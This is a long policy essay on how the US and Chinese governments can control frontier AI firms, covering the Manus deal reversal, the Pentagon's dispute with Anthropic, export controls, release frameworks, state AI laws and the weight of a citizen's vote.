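China has gone furthest in treating a company as its own after the company left the country. The company made Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. It built Manus on other companies' models, so it is not a frontier firm, but Meta, which wanted the technology, is one.

Butterfly Effect, the maker of Manus, started in China in 2022. In the spring of 2025, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round in the company. According to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), Butterfly Effect had offices in Beijing and Wuhan before it laid off staff in China and presented itself as a Singaporean company that summer. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) connects the move to American restrictions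 on investment in Chinese AI firms. Meta bought the company on 29 December for more than $2 billion.

Chinese authorities began investigating almost immediately. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that two of the founders could not leave China during the review. China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, later ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

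Meta complied, and by June it had cut its operational and data ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete data that some users had created since the sale. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called this a rare reversal of a major international technology deal. By September the founders were back in charge, but the company's ownership was still unsettled. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talks that could make the Chinese company Tencent its largest shareholder.

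When Beijing intervened, Manus was not Chinese under any of the three usual tests of a firm's nationality. Its parent had reincorporated in Singapore, its headquarters were there, and its owner, Meta, was American. Under the Barcelona Traction rule, Singapore would have been the country entitled to complain on its behalf. China had power over Manus because the founders were within its reach and had developed the technology in China. Meta also had a reason to avoid a dispute with Beijing, because Chinese advertisers provide about a tenth of its revenue.

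The founders' citizenship may not have been decisive. If they had become Singaporeans before the sale, Chinese officials could still have objected that the technology came from China, and Chinese law also allows exit bans on foreigners. Any founder who stayed in Singapore, whether Singaporean or Chinese, would have been much harder to reach. The Chinese government has easier ways to control companies that never leave China, including "golden shares" that give it special rights.

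The outcome for owners is clearer. Meta had the money and a willing seller, but China's veto prevented it from keeping what it had bought. If Tencent takes the largest stake, the veto will have helped replace an American buyer with a Chinese one.

### A founder who became a citizen

Elon Musk, who controls the company behind SpaceXAI, is a naturalised American. The counterfactual test here is to imagine that he had kept his green card and never become a citizen, with everything else unchanged.

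Much of his position would be the same if he were a permanent resident instead of a citizen. A permanent resident can found an American company, own all of it and run it. Under export law, he could still see his engineers' work. He could also have spent nearly $300 million on the 2024 elections, because the federal ban on foreign money in elections exempts permanent residents.

Green card holders are treated less favorably under investment law than under export law. The Committee on Foreign Investment counts them as foreign nationals, so it could have reviewed Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 if he had still been a green card holder rather than a citizen. The committee might well have approved the purchase, but it could have delayed it or imposed conditions. Musk merged Twitter into xAI in 2025, which gave the AI company a huge supply of text.

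Military work would have been a bigger obstacle. Only citizens can get a full US security clearance, and a company under foreign control has to limit its owner's power before it can do classified work. In some cases the owner must hand most of his voting rights to American citizens the government has approved. SpaceX launches spy satellites, so without citizenship Musk might have had to choose between that business and personal control of the company, which now owns his AI laboratory. His naturalisation therefore probably affected who holds decision power over a frontier firm.

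The same change would matter much less for one of Anthropic's seven founders. A founder without citizenship would not control the Class F share alone, and the company could keep her away from classified projects while the others handled them. If four of the seven were foreign, they could outvote the rest, and the government would have a stronger reason to treat Anthropic as foreign-controlled.

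## What a home government can make an AI firm do

If the seven founders who control Anthropic were all Canadian, the company would still have its offices in San Francisco and its money in American banks, so the US government could give it nearly the same orders as it can now. The government's legal powers can stop a company from selling a model much more easily than they can make its engineers build one.

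### Laws and licences

Congress has the broadest powers. It could make frontier firms get approval before they train or release a model, or it could force an owner to sell, as it did with TikTok. The main limit is that Congress has to agree on a bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it had three serious ones to consider by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go as far as full licensing, requiring government approval before an advanced model is released.

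A president can't set up a mandatory licensing system alone. According to Just Security, it needs a statute, existing or new, that permits it, and courts would likely stop any attempt without plausible statutory backing.

American states can also regulate the firms. California's SB 53 already makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the laboratories.

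### Export controls and emergency powers

Export controls work faster because the executive branch can change them without asking Congress. The June order took two models off the market in one evening. However, export controls cover only exports and releases to foreign persons. A rule on model weights themselves would have had a firmer legal basis than the June order. The Biden administration had planned an export category for weights, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, as Harvard Law Review notes.

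The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The AI safety group Redwood Research thinks frontier AI slipping out of American control would probably count as such a threat. Its *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* also argues that the courts' recent ruling against Trump's tariffs doesn't weaken the power to block transactions, because tariffs are taxes and an asset freeze is a restriction.

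Congress excluded "informational materials" from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and in 2020 judges relied partly on that exclusion when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A frontier firm could make the same argument about a model's answers, though hardly about a shipment of chips.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill government orders before others. If an engine maker has promised its next hundred engines to an airline and the Pentagon needs them, the airline has to wait. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warned Anthropic that he might use the act to obtain Claude without the company's usage restrictions.

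It is doubtful that the act reaches that far. Its regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale or orders something the supplier doesn't provide. Anthropic could have argued that its ban on autonomous weapons was a regular term, and that a version of Claude retrained for such weapons would be a different product. Hegseth did not carry out this threat, so no court had to decide.

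The Defense Production Act also lets the government demand information from firms. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests, until President Trump repealed his order. A government worried about a firm's secrecy may find this power more useful than the power to have its own orders filled first.

### Shares and nationalisation

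In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly money it had already promised as grants. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most questions, so it gained little control.

The U.S. government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a small holding with special rights, is far more powerful. It lets the president veto plans to move the company's headquarters or production abroad. The government could demand the share because Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, needed its approval to buy U.S. Steel.

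A frontier firm that wants neither a grant nor a foreign buyer has no such reason to agree. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim and colleagues. At that price, a 10% stake would cost about $130 billion, and the founders could still outvote the government with their special share.

Nationalisation would remove the founders, but the president would need Congress to authorise it. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Redwood Research says that the sections of the Defense Production Act that would allow such a seizure have expired. If Congress passed a new law, the government would have to pay the owners fair compensation.

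A home government that took over an AI firm would own its computers and model weights, so a takeover would be a fairly reliable way to get the firm's current model. It would be a poor way to get the next model, because the staff who would build it could resign.

### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The government can also use its position as a customer. Like any customer, it can stop buying from a firm, but it can also tell its other suppliers to do the same. The US government tried this in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic over the terms for the military's use of Claude.

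Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act if Amodei refused. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

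Amodei refused. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which supply its computing power and sell to the Pentagon. A few days later, on the day Anthropic received formal notice of its label, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

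The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the results conflict.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the label | A procurement law from 2010 | A supply chain security law from 2018 |
| Winner | Anthropic | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its function |
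| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a hearing. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, so her ruling could not restore Anthropic's contract.

The Washington judges read the 2018 law as covering even a supplier with good intentions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes them as holding that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it has no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority replied that the company still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use an old version forever.

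Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion, and she warned that any company replacing Anthropic could also have to choose between accepting the secretary's terms and being labeled a security threat. Her reading seems more natural for a law that mentions sabotage, but the majority's reading is in force.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive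 in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The label under the 2018 law remains in place for now. In September, Pentagon officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had punished the firm and found other suppliers, but it had not made Anthropic accept the terms.

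The rulings also bear on nationality. Judge Lin noted that the older law lets the Pentagon act without the usual hearing, presumably because Congress was thinking of hostile foreigners, most of whom have no right to one under the US Constitution. Anthropic did have that right, so being an American company gave it some protection in California. It made less difference in Washington, because the majority's "any person" covers American and foreign companies alike.

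### The unpublished rules for releasing models

While the lawsuits continued, the White House was gaining influence over model releases in another way. An executive order of 2 June directed officials to design secret tests to identify the most capable models and a voluntary framework for developers to share those models early. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed the export order on Anthropic.

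OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company was working with officials towards general access. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given its approval. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July Anthropic and OpenAI also needed government approval for their lists of trusted partners, although the White House still called participation voluntary.

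Officials finished the framework at the start of August and showed it to more than ten companies at a closed meeting. The Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that the framework gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release and excludes models with published weights. The level of hacking ability that brings a model under the framework is secret.

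The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. The think tank opposes the administration, but its reasoning doesn't depend on its politics. A company that has watched the government shut down a rival's product will probably agree to a request it could legally refuse. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, similarly said that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House thinks its model threatens national security.

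The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what this leaves uncertain, including which models the framework covers and whether a firm under the framework may share a model with a foreign government. Conner also wrote the think tank's analysis, so the two assessments are not independent. But Hashim and colleagues independently described the MONITOR Act in December as a formal version of the administration's current approach.

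The government has since asked for more. On 30 September six companies signed what the White House called "morally binding" commitments on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In October a new presidential task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It is unknown whether a firm could miss that deadline without punishment.

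### How China controls its firms

China's rules on releases are clearer than America's. Since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services.

A published technical standard sets out much of what a company must show when it files. The company prepares a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, many of them political, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample. The model may also refuse no more than 5% of questions it should answer, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses everything. The filing requirement lets officials block services offered to the public, but the rules do not apply to research that a company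 keeps internal.

The Chinese government also owns golden shares. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's directors. A state fund took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. A 1% stake ordinarily carries almost no voting power, so the government's power comes from the board seat and any special rights attached to the shares. These stakes seem to concern online content more than AI research.

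Informal pressure may matter more than formal powers. In 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. Executives who remember this may do what officials want without a written order.

But technical problems can limit even this pressure. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. DeepSeek tried, but after repeated technical failures it went back to chips from the American company Nvidia for training.

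### Whether a firm could leave the United States

A government loses most of these powers over a company that moves away. Elon Musk moved SpaceX's headquarters from California to Texas in 2024 after objecting to a California law, so companies can credibly threaten to leave an American state. Redwood Research argues that they can't credibly threaten to leave the United States.

To escape American control, a frontier firm would have to take its chips, money, staff and weights abroad. Shipping its own chips to another country would count as an export, even if it didn't sell them. Smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier firm would have to move millions, out of data centres that officials can easily find. The president could use emergency powers to freeze money and block the transfer of weights. Any bank that wanted to keep its American business would refuse to help.

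Staff are the hardest for a government to keep from leaving. Redwood Research accepts that individuals could leave with their own savings, and the United States has nothing like China's travel approvals for AI researchers. But they probably could not catch up with their former firms from memory alone. They would have no model weights and would struggle to buy chips, because the US government could threaten to cut foreign chipmakers off from American equipment and software.

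One objection from readers of the essay was that export rules do not currently list AI weights, so moving them may not be illegal. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't help a firm for long. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June with only a letter, and it could send another while a firm was still preparing to move.

Another reader pointed out that a frontier firm needn't own data centres, so it could move to Europe and rent American ones. It would then still depend on owners who obey American law. A third, stronger objection is that over two years or more, the location of today's chips matters less than where companies install new ones, and most advanced chips come from factories outside the United States. A firm could gradually put its new computers abroad without shipping anything out of the country. Redwood Research expects the government to notice and resist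 a gradual move too, but Redwood has no good estimate of how each firm's computing power is divided between countries.

The US government's will to keep AI at home is also uncertain. Trump has allowed chip sales to China and data centres in the Middle East, which is hard to reconcile with that aim. The essay's author replied that American companies profit from those sales and that the government can stop them later, whereas bringing back a company that had left would be very difficult. This seems right for an outright departure by OpenAI or Anthropic, but less convincing for a steady loss of researchers. Former staff of Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French AI company Mistral, and the US government did not object.

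Finally, a firm that wants to leave needs somewhere to go, and Europe has less venture capital. By one reader's figures, venture capitalists invested $340 billion in the United States in 2025 and $58 billion in Europe. Another reader suggested that the essay had overlooked a simpler reason to stay: Americans run the laboratories and may not want to leave their country. Their citizenship, or at least their attachment to the country, would then keep the firm within the government's reach. If Redwood Research is right, though, the government could reach the firm even without that attachment.

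### When a threat works

A simple model explains why firms obey some threats and defy others. Suppose complying with a demand would cost a firm *c*, and moving abroad would cost *r*. If the firm refuses, it faces a probability *p* that the government imposes a penalty *F* and that the penalty survives in court. The firm complies if *c* is less than both *pF* and *r*.

All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars. Complying costs the company $2 billion, and the penalty is a ban that would cost it $10 billion.

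| Situation | Chance of a lasting ban | Expected penalty | Cost of moving | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | 50% | 5 | 100 | Complies |
| Courts will probably stop the ban | 10% | 1 | 100 | Refuses |
| Moving is easy | 50% | 5 | 1 | Leaves |
| Government can't do without the company | 0% | 0 | 100 | Refuses |

In the ordinary case, the company complies because complying costs $2 billion, less than the $5 billion it expects to lose by refusing or the $100 billion it would spend on moving. It would refuse if the chance of a lasting ban fell below 20%. The cost of moving affects the decision only if it falls below $2 billion, which is why Redwood Research's argument matters. If moving is nearly impossible, the company would refuse only if it expected to survive the penalty.

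The chance of a ban depends on the government's own costs. Suppose losing the company's model would cost the government $3 billion, and backing down would cost it $4 billion because other companies would stop taking its threats seriously. The government would rather carry out the ban, so its threat is credible. If it relied on the model so heavily that a ban would cost it $6 billion, it would back down, and a company that knew this could safely refuse.

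This is why the number of frontier firms matters. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and because it could use their models, it would lose less by banning Claude. If Anthropic were the only frontier firm in the country, the same threat would have been much less credible. Domination by a few firms therefore weakens the government, but far less than domination by one firm would.

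Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February and obeyed the Commerce Department in June. The model can explain both decisions. In June, Anthropic would lose sales of two new models if it complied, but it could face criminal prosecution if it didn't. After it refused the Pentagon, the company told the court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue during 2026. But it also said that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and some staff might have resigned if it had dropped them. It may also have expected to win in court.

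Because nobody can observe how much Anthropic's managers valued their principles or what odds their lawyers gave them, the model could fit almost any decision after the fact. It is more useful for predicting the effect of a change, such as a court ruling that makes penalties more likely to last. If the September judgment stands, the next supplier should be quicker to accept the Pentagon's terms.

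### Soft nationalisation

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, published a forecast called *Soft Nationalization*. They thought the US government would probably leave AI laboratories in private hands but gradually gain control over them, adding oversight and restrictions as AI became more important to national security.

Much of this forecast has come true. The government now tests models before release, influences who gets them early, and asks for incident reports and outside audits, though it has not nationalised any frontier firm. It has justified most of these steps on national security grounds. The forecast looked poor in January 2025, when Trump repealed Biden's reporting requirements, but less than two years later the Center for American Progress described Biden's rules as small compared with Trump's.

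The word "gradual" fits less well, because the administration took on a role in OpenAI's releases within weeks of the June order. Its measures against Anthropic also look more like a dispute than a plan, especially since government agencies were adopting Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon called the company a risk.

If any regulation counts as soft nationalisation, almost every future between no rules and a complete takeover would confirm the forecast. A stricter test is whether the government has begun to choose what the firms build. So far it mostly decides when models come out and who gets them. It has veto power and some influence over safety work, but the firms still make the decisions about their research.

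### Firms that help write their own rules

Frontier firms saw the release framework before the public did, and officials were still discussing its details with them at the August meeting. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, open-source developers were largely left out of this preview. Firms that have read the rules can prepare for them, which gives them an advantage over smaller rivals that have to guess what the rules are.

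The firms may soon write some of the rules. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the head of the Super Intelligence Force may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards. If they do, the government could end up using a deadline to enforce standards that the firms chose.

The firms also lobby for different laws. 高 reports that OpenAI wants a single federal standard to replace state laws, and hopes to get it by having several large states pass similar laws that Congress then adopts. Anthropic wants mandatory tests and government power to block dangerous models, but it opposes overriding state laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong. Google favours an independent auditing body with industry support and federal oversight. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia campaigned against early restrictions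 on open models, and the framework leaves those models out for now.

This lobbying is good evidence that firms influence the government, but not that they command it. Companies lobby because the government will make the decision. The firms also want incompatible things, so some of them must lose.

Disagreement among firms protects the public only on the questions that divide them, so the reply is weaker where they agree. If they all prefer to choose their own auditors, for example, and officials lack the expertise to object, the government may keep its veto but rarely use it against them.

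The government's dependence on the firms' services is a more serious limit. Trump allowed a six-month phase-out because agencies couldn't stop using Claude at once. The Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified work off Claude about seven months after the dispute began, so its dependence on Anthropic was temporary, but it still had to buy models from some frontier firm. The government can punish one firm at a time, but it would find it much harder to enforce a demand that all of them refused.

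### The firm's address and its people's passports

We can compare the effects of location and citizenship by changing one at a time. Suppose first that everyone at Anthropic became Canadian, but the company stayed in San Francisco. The US government could still freeze its money, block its exports and stop buying from it. The government would also gain some power, because the company would have more to lose by refusing a demand. Staff without green cards would need visas, and a deemed export order could cut off their access to the company's models.

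Suppose instead that everyone at Anthropic was American, but the company and its computers had always been in Toronto. The US government could still restrict the company's supply of chips and its sales in the United States. But even with an all-American staff, the US government couldn't search the company's offices, seize its weights or compel it under the Defense Production Act, and Canada would have the first claim to regulate it.

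A government can restrict the work its citizens do for foreign firms. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department required "US persons", including citizens and green card holders, to get a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if they lived there. Several Chinese companies then removed American staff from this work. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, had been a US citizen, but by 2025 his company's annual report listed him as Chinese. Washington could apply the rule to Yin without controlling AMEC's factories, but a change of citizenship could help him escape it.

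Under a similar rule for AI, the US government could order the Americans at the imaginary company in Toronto to stop work, while their Canadian colleagues could continue. The Americans would have to choose between their jobs and the risk of prosecution when they went home. Citizenship therefore matters most to a home government's power when the firm is abroad. Today's American frontier firms have their headquarters, bankers and most of their computers in the United States, and the government can control what leaves the building without knowing the nationality of anyone inside.

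## What a citizen's vote adds

The officials who took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 worked for a president American voters elected in 2024. Hardly any of those voters can have been thinking about export controls on AI models when they chose him. A vote gives an American some power over frontier AI only if it can affect what a firm does, and several steps have to succeed before it can.

### From the ballot to the firm

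Take a voter in Sacramento who wants OpenAI to report dangerous failures of its models. She gets this through politics only if five things happen:

1. Voters elect candidates who favour a reporting rule over candidates who oppose it.
2. The legislature passes a statute, and the governor or president signs it.
3. An agency turns the statute into working rules.
4. Officials find violations and punish them.
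5. OpenAI changes its conduct.

Failure at any step can leave the company unchanged. If each step had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, all of them would succeed only about a third of the time. A president can skip the second step by using powers from older statutes, as in June, but voters then have to wait for the next election to respond.

### State laws on frontier AI

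In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed the milder SB 53. Under this law, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it, the firms, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. A firm must report a serious incident within 15 days and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation.

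The firms influenced the result. According to Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025), the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them. His *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers. That protection mainly covers staff whose job is to manage the most serious risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may not qualify.

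Even so, California's voters now have a law that binds firms whose managers they cannot vote out. The fourth step is the doubtful one, because although anyone can see whether a firm has published a safety plan, officials need information from inside the firm to tell whether it follows the plan. Ziosi and colleagues think the state still has to build its testing capacity and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

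New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives firms only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has since passed a law too. The laws in all three states focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These rules give officials information they lacked, which may influence a firm, but its managers still decide what to build.

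A Texan had no more say over California's SB 53 than a Brazilian did, although both may be safer because of it. Only citizens who live in a state can influence its laws by voting.

### Bills that stalled in Congress

Texans can vote for members of Congress, but there the chain has mostly failed at the second step. Three bills before the House or Senate in September 2026 had sponsors from both parties.

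| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
| Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | Require a "kill switch" in the most powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |

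Under a proposed bipartisan bill, a firm that ignored a shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

None of the bills had enough support to advance. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Trump called the danger a "hoax". CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats wanted to delay the September recess until Congress passed safeguards. But the Speaker largely controls which bills the House votes on, so a popular bill can fail without any member having to vote against it.

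The Obernolte–Trahan bill also shows that a citizen's state and federal votes can work against each other. A Californian who helped elect the legislators behind SB 53 could lose much of that law to a bill her member of Congress supported.

Social media regulation failed later, at the enforcement stage. Congress passed a law to force the sale of TikTok, but Trump postponed enforcing it for a year. Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, calls the law a ban that "no one bothered to enforce" and the only thing Americans got from years of angry hearings. Juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico did more by accepting that addictive design can cause harm. State attorneys general obtained a settlement of about $17 billion from Meta.

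Jurors in American courts must be citizens, and most state attorneys general are elected. Citizens therefore had some power over the platforms even after Congress had failed to act, though that power took most of a decade to have an effect, and much of the harm had already happened. Newton doubts that there will be that much time to respond to AI.

### What citizens, residents and visitors may do

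Citizens have some political rights that nobody else has. The table compares three people who live in the United States. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give the money to candidates.

| | Citizen | Green card holder | Foreigner on a work visa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for president and Congress | Yes | No | No |
| Hold elected federal office | Yes, with conditions | No | No |
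| Sit on a jury | Yes | No | No |
| Give to a federal candidate or super PAC | Yes | Yes | No |
| Work for a frontier firm | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the visa allows it |
| Buy from a frontier firm or invest in it | Yes | Yes, though some stakes need review | Yes, with more restrictions |
| Publish and protest | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Members of the House must have been citizens for at least seven years, and senators for at least nine. A president must have been a citizen from birth, so Elon Musk can help elect a president but cannot hold the office.

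Green card holders, like citizens, can lawfully donate to US political campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave $1 million to a network of super PACs that favours AI regulation. A colleague with a green card could lawfully have done the same, but it would have been an offence for a colleague on a work visa. On the counterfactual test, naturalisation would give the green card holder one vote but leave her power to donate unchanged.

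The rights in the last row can matter more than a vote. A foreign researcher who cannot vote may still change thousands of votes by publishing a convincing essay about a dangerous model, though her visa makes criticism riskier for her than for a citizen.

### How much one vote counts

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, calculated the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 presidential election. They multiplied the probability that the winner would need the voter's state to reach a majority in the electoral college by the probability that the state's vote would be tied in that case. They estimated both from state-by-state forecasts a week before the election. The average chance was about 1 in 60 million. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado it was about 1 in 10 million.

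A vote that decides an election changes a decision about AI only if the candidates would decide it differently. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the other candidate, once elected, would reverse a particular decision, such as whether firms need a licence to release advanced models. The average voter's chance of changing that decision is a fifth of their 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, or 1 in 300 million.

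A citizen's vote can be compared with the influence of a hypothetical donor whose money brings out 10,000 extra voters in a state like New Mexico, and with that of a hypothetical senior researcher whose advice has a 1% chance of changing whether her firm releases its next model. These figures are invented, but the gaps in influence are so large that moderate errors would not close them.

| Person | Chance of changing a decision about AI | Compared with the average voter |
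|---|---|---|
| Average voter | 1 in 300 million | 1 |
| Voter in New Mexico | 1 in 50 million | 6 times |
| Large donor | 1 in 5,000 | 60,000 times |
| Senior researcher | 1 in 100 | 3 million times |

A licensing rule would matter more than the researcher's decision, because it would apply to every firm for years, while she might delay one model at one firm. That narrows the gap, but hardly by a factor of three million. An American researcher has much more influence over frontier AI through her job than through her vote, so a Brazilian colleague in the same job loses very little influence by being unable to vote in American elections.

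### Why tiny chances add up to large power

Voters have power as a group even when no single vote decides the result. Suppose a town votes on whether to ban a data centre, and the ban wins by 600 votes to 401. The ban would still have won without any one supporter's vote, but if 200 supporters had stayed at home, it would have lost by one vote.

The chance of casting the deciding vote also falls more slowly than people often assume as the electorate grows. *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024) includes a message from the philosopher Toby Ord describing a proof that in an election with *n* voters, the chance can't be much lower than 1/*n* unless the result is a foregone conclusion. The proof assumes that the forecast of each side's vote share has a single peak, and it applies to simple elections without an electoral college. The 2008 estimate is still of the same order as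 1/*n*. About 131 million people voted, and the average chance was roughly 2 in 131 million.

Ord adds that the stakes grow with *n* just as the chance of casting the deciding vote shrinks. If one candidate's AI policy would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, electing that candidate is worth $30 billion in total. A 1 in 60 million chance of doing so is worth $500, which easily justifies an hour spent waiting to vote. In a country half the size, the chance would be about twice as large and the total benefit half as large, so the vote would be worth about the same.

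For the voter herself, the same chance is worth far less than a cent. Voting can therefore make sense as a way to help others even when it is nearly worthless as a way to benefit herself. Citizens also have a reason to know little about AI policy, since studying it takes more effort than the personal benefit justifies, and officials and firms can more easily ignore badly informed voters.

### Whether policy follows opinion

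Political scientists disagree about how much governments respond to ordinary citizens. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared about 1,800 proposed American policies with the preferences of middle-income and affluent people and the positions of interest groups. Their main finding was that economic elites and business groups have "substantial independent" influence on policy, while average citizens have little or none. Bashir (2015) quotes this finding and then criticises it.

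A group's independent influence is hard to measure. If middle-income and affluent people both want a law and Congress passes it, researchers can't tell whose wishes counted. They have to rely on cases where the groups disagree, which are few. *When Do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that the two groups took the same side on about nine proposals in ten. When they took opposite sides, the affluent won 53% of the time.

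The practical effect may be small. Enns (2015) calculates in *Reconsidering the Middle* that about 20 policies, or 1.1% of the proposals, would have turned out differently between 1981 and 2004 if the government had treated middle-income people as well as the affluent where their preferences clearly diverged. Bashir used a simulation to argue that the original statistical test underestimates the influence of the middle, but Gilens and Page disputed this in a reply.

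Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, accepts that ordinary Americans often get what they want, but argues that this is because richer people happen to want it too, so they could lose it whenever the two groups disagree. This second point seems more important for AI, because a count of 20 policies gives equal weight to a tax credit and a law on frontier models. If affluent Americans own shares in AI firms while everyone else fears for their jobs, AI policy could be one of the rare cases where the two groups disagree.

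Money has limited political influence, however. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), an exchange between Andrew Gelman and Enns, Gelman suggests treating the claim that politicians listen to the rich as relative. He points out that wealthy backers could not get Andrew Cuomo elected mayor of New York.

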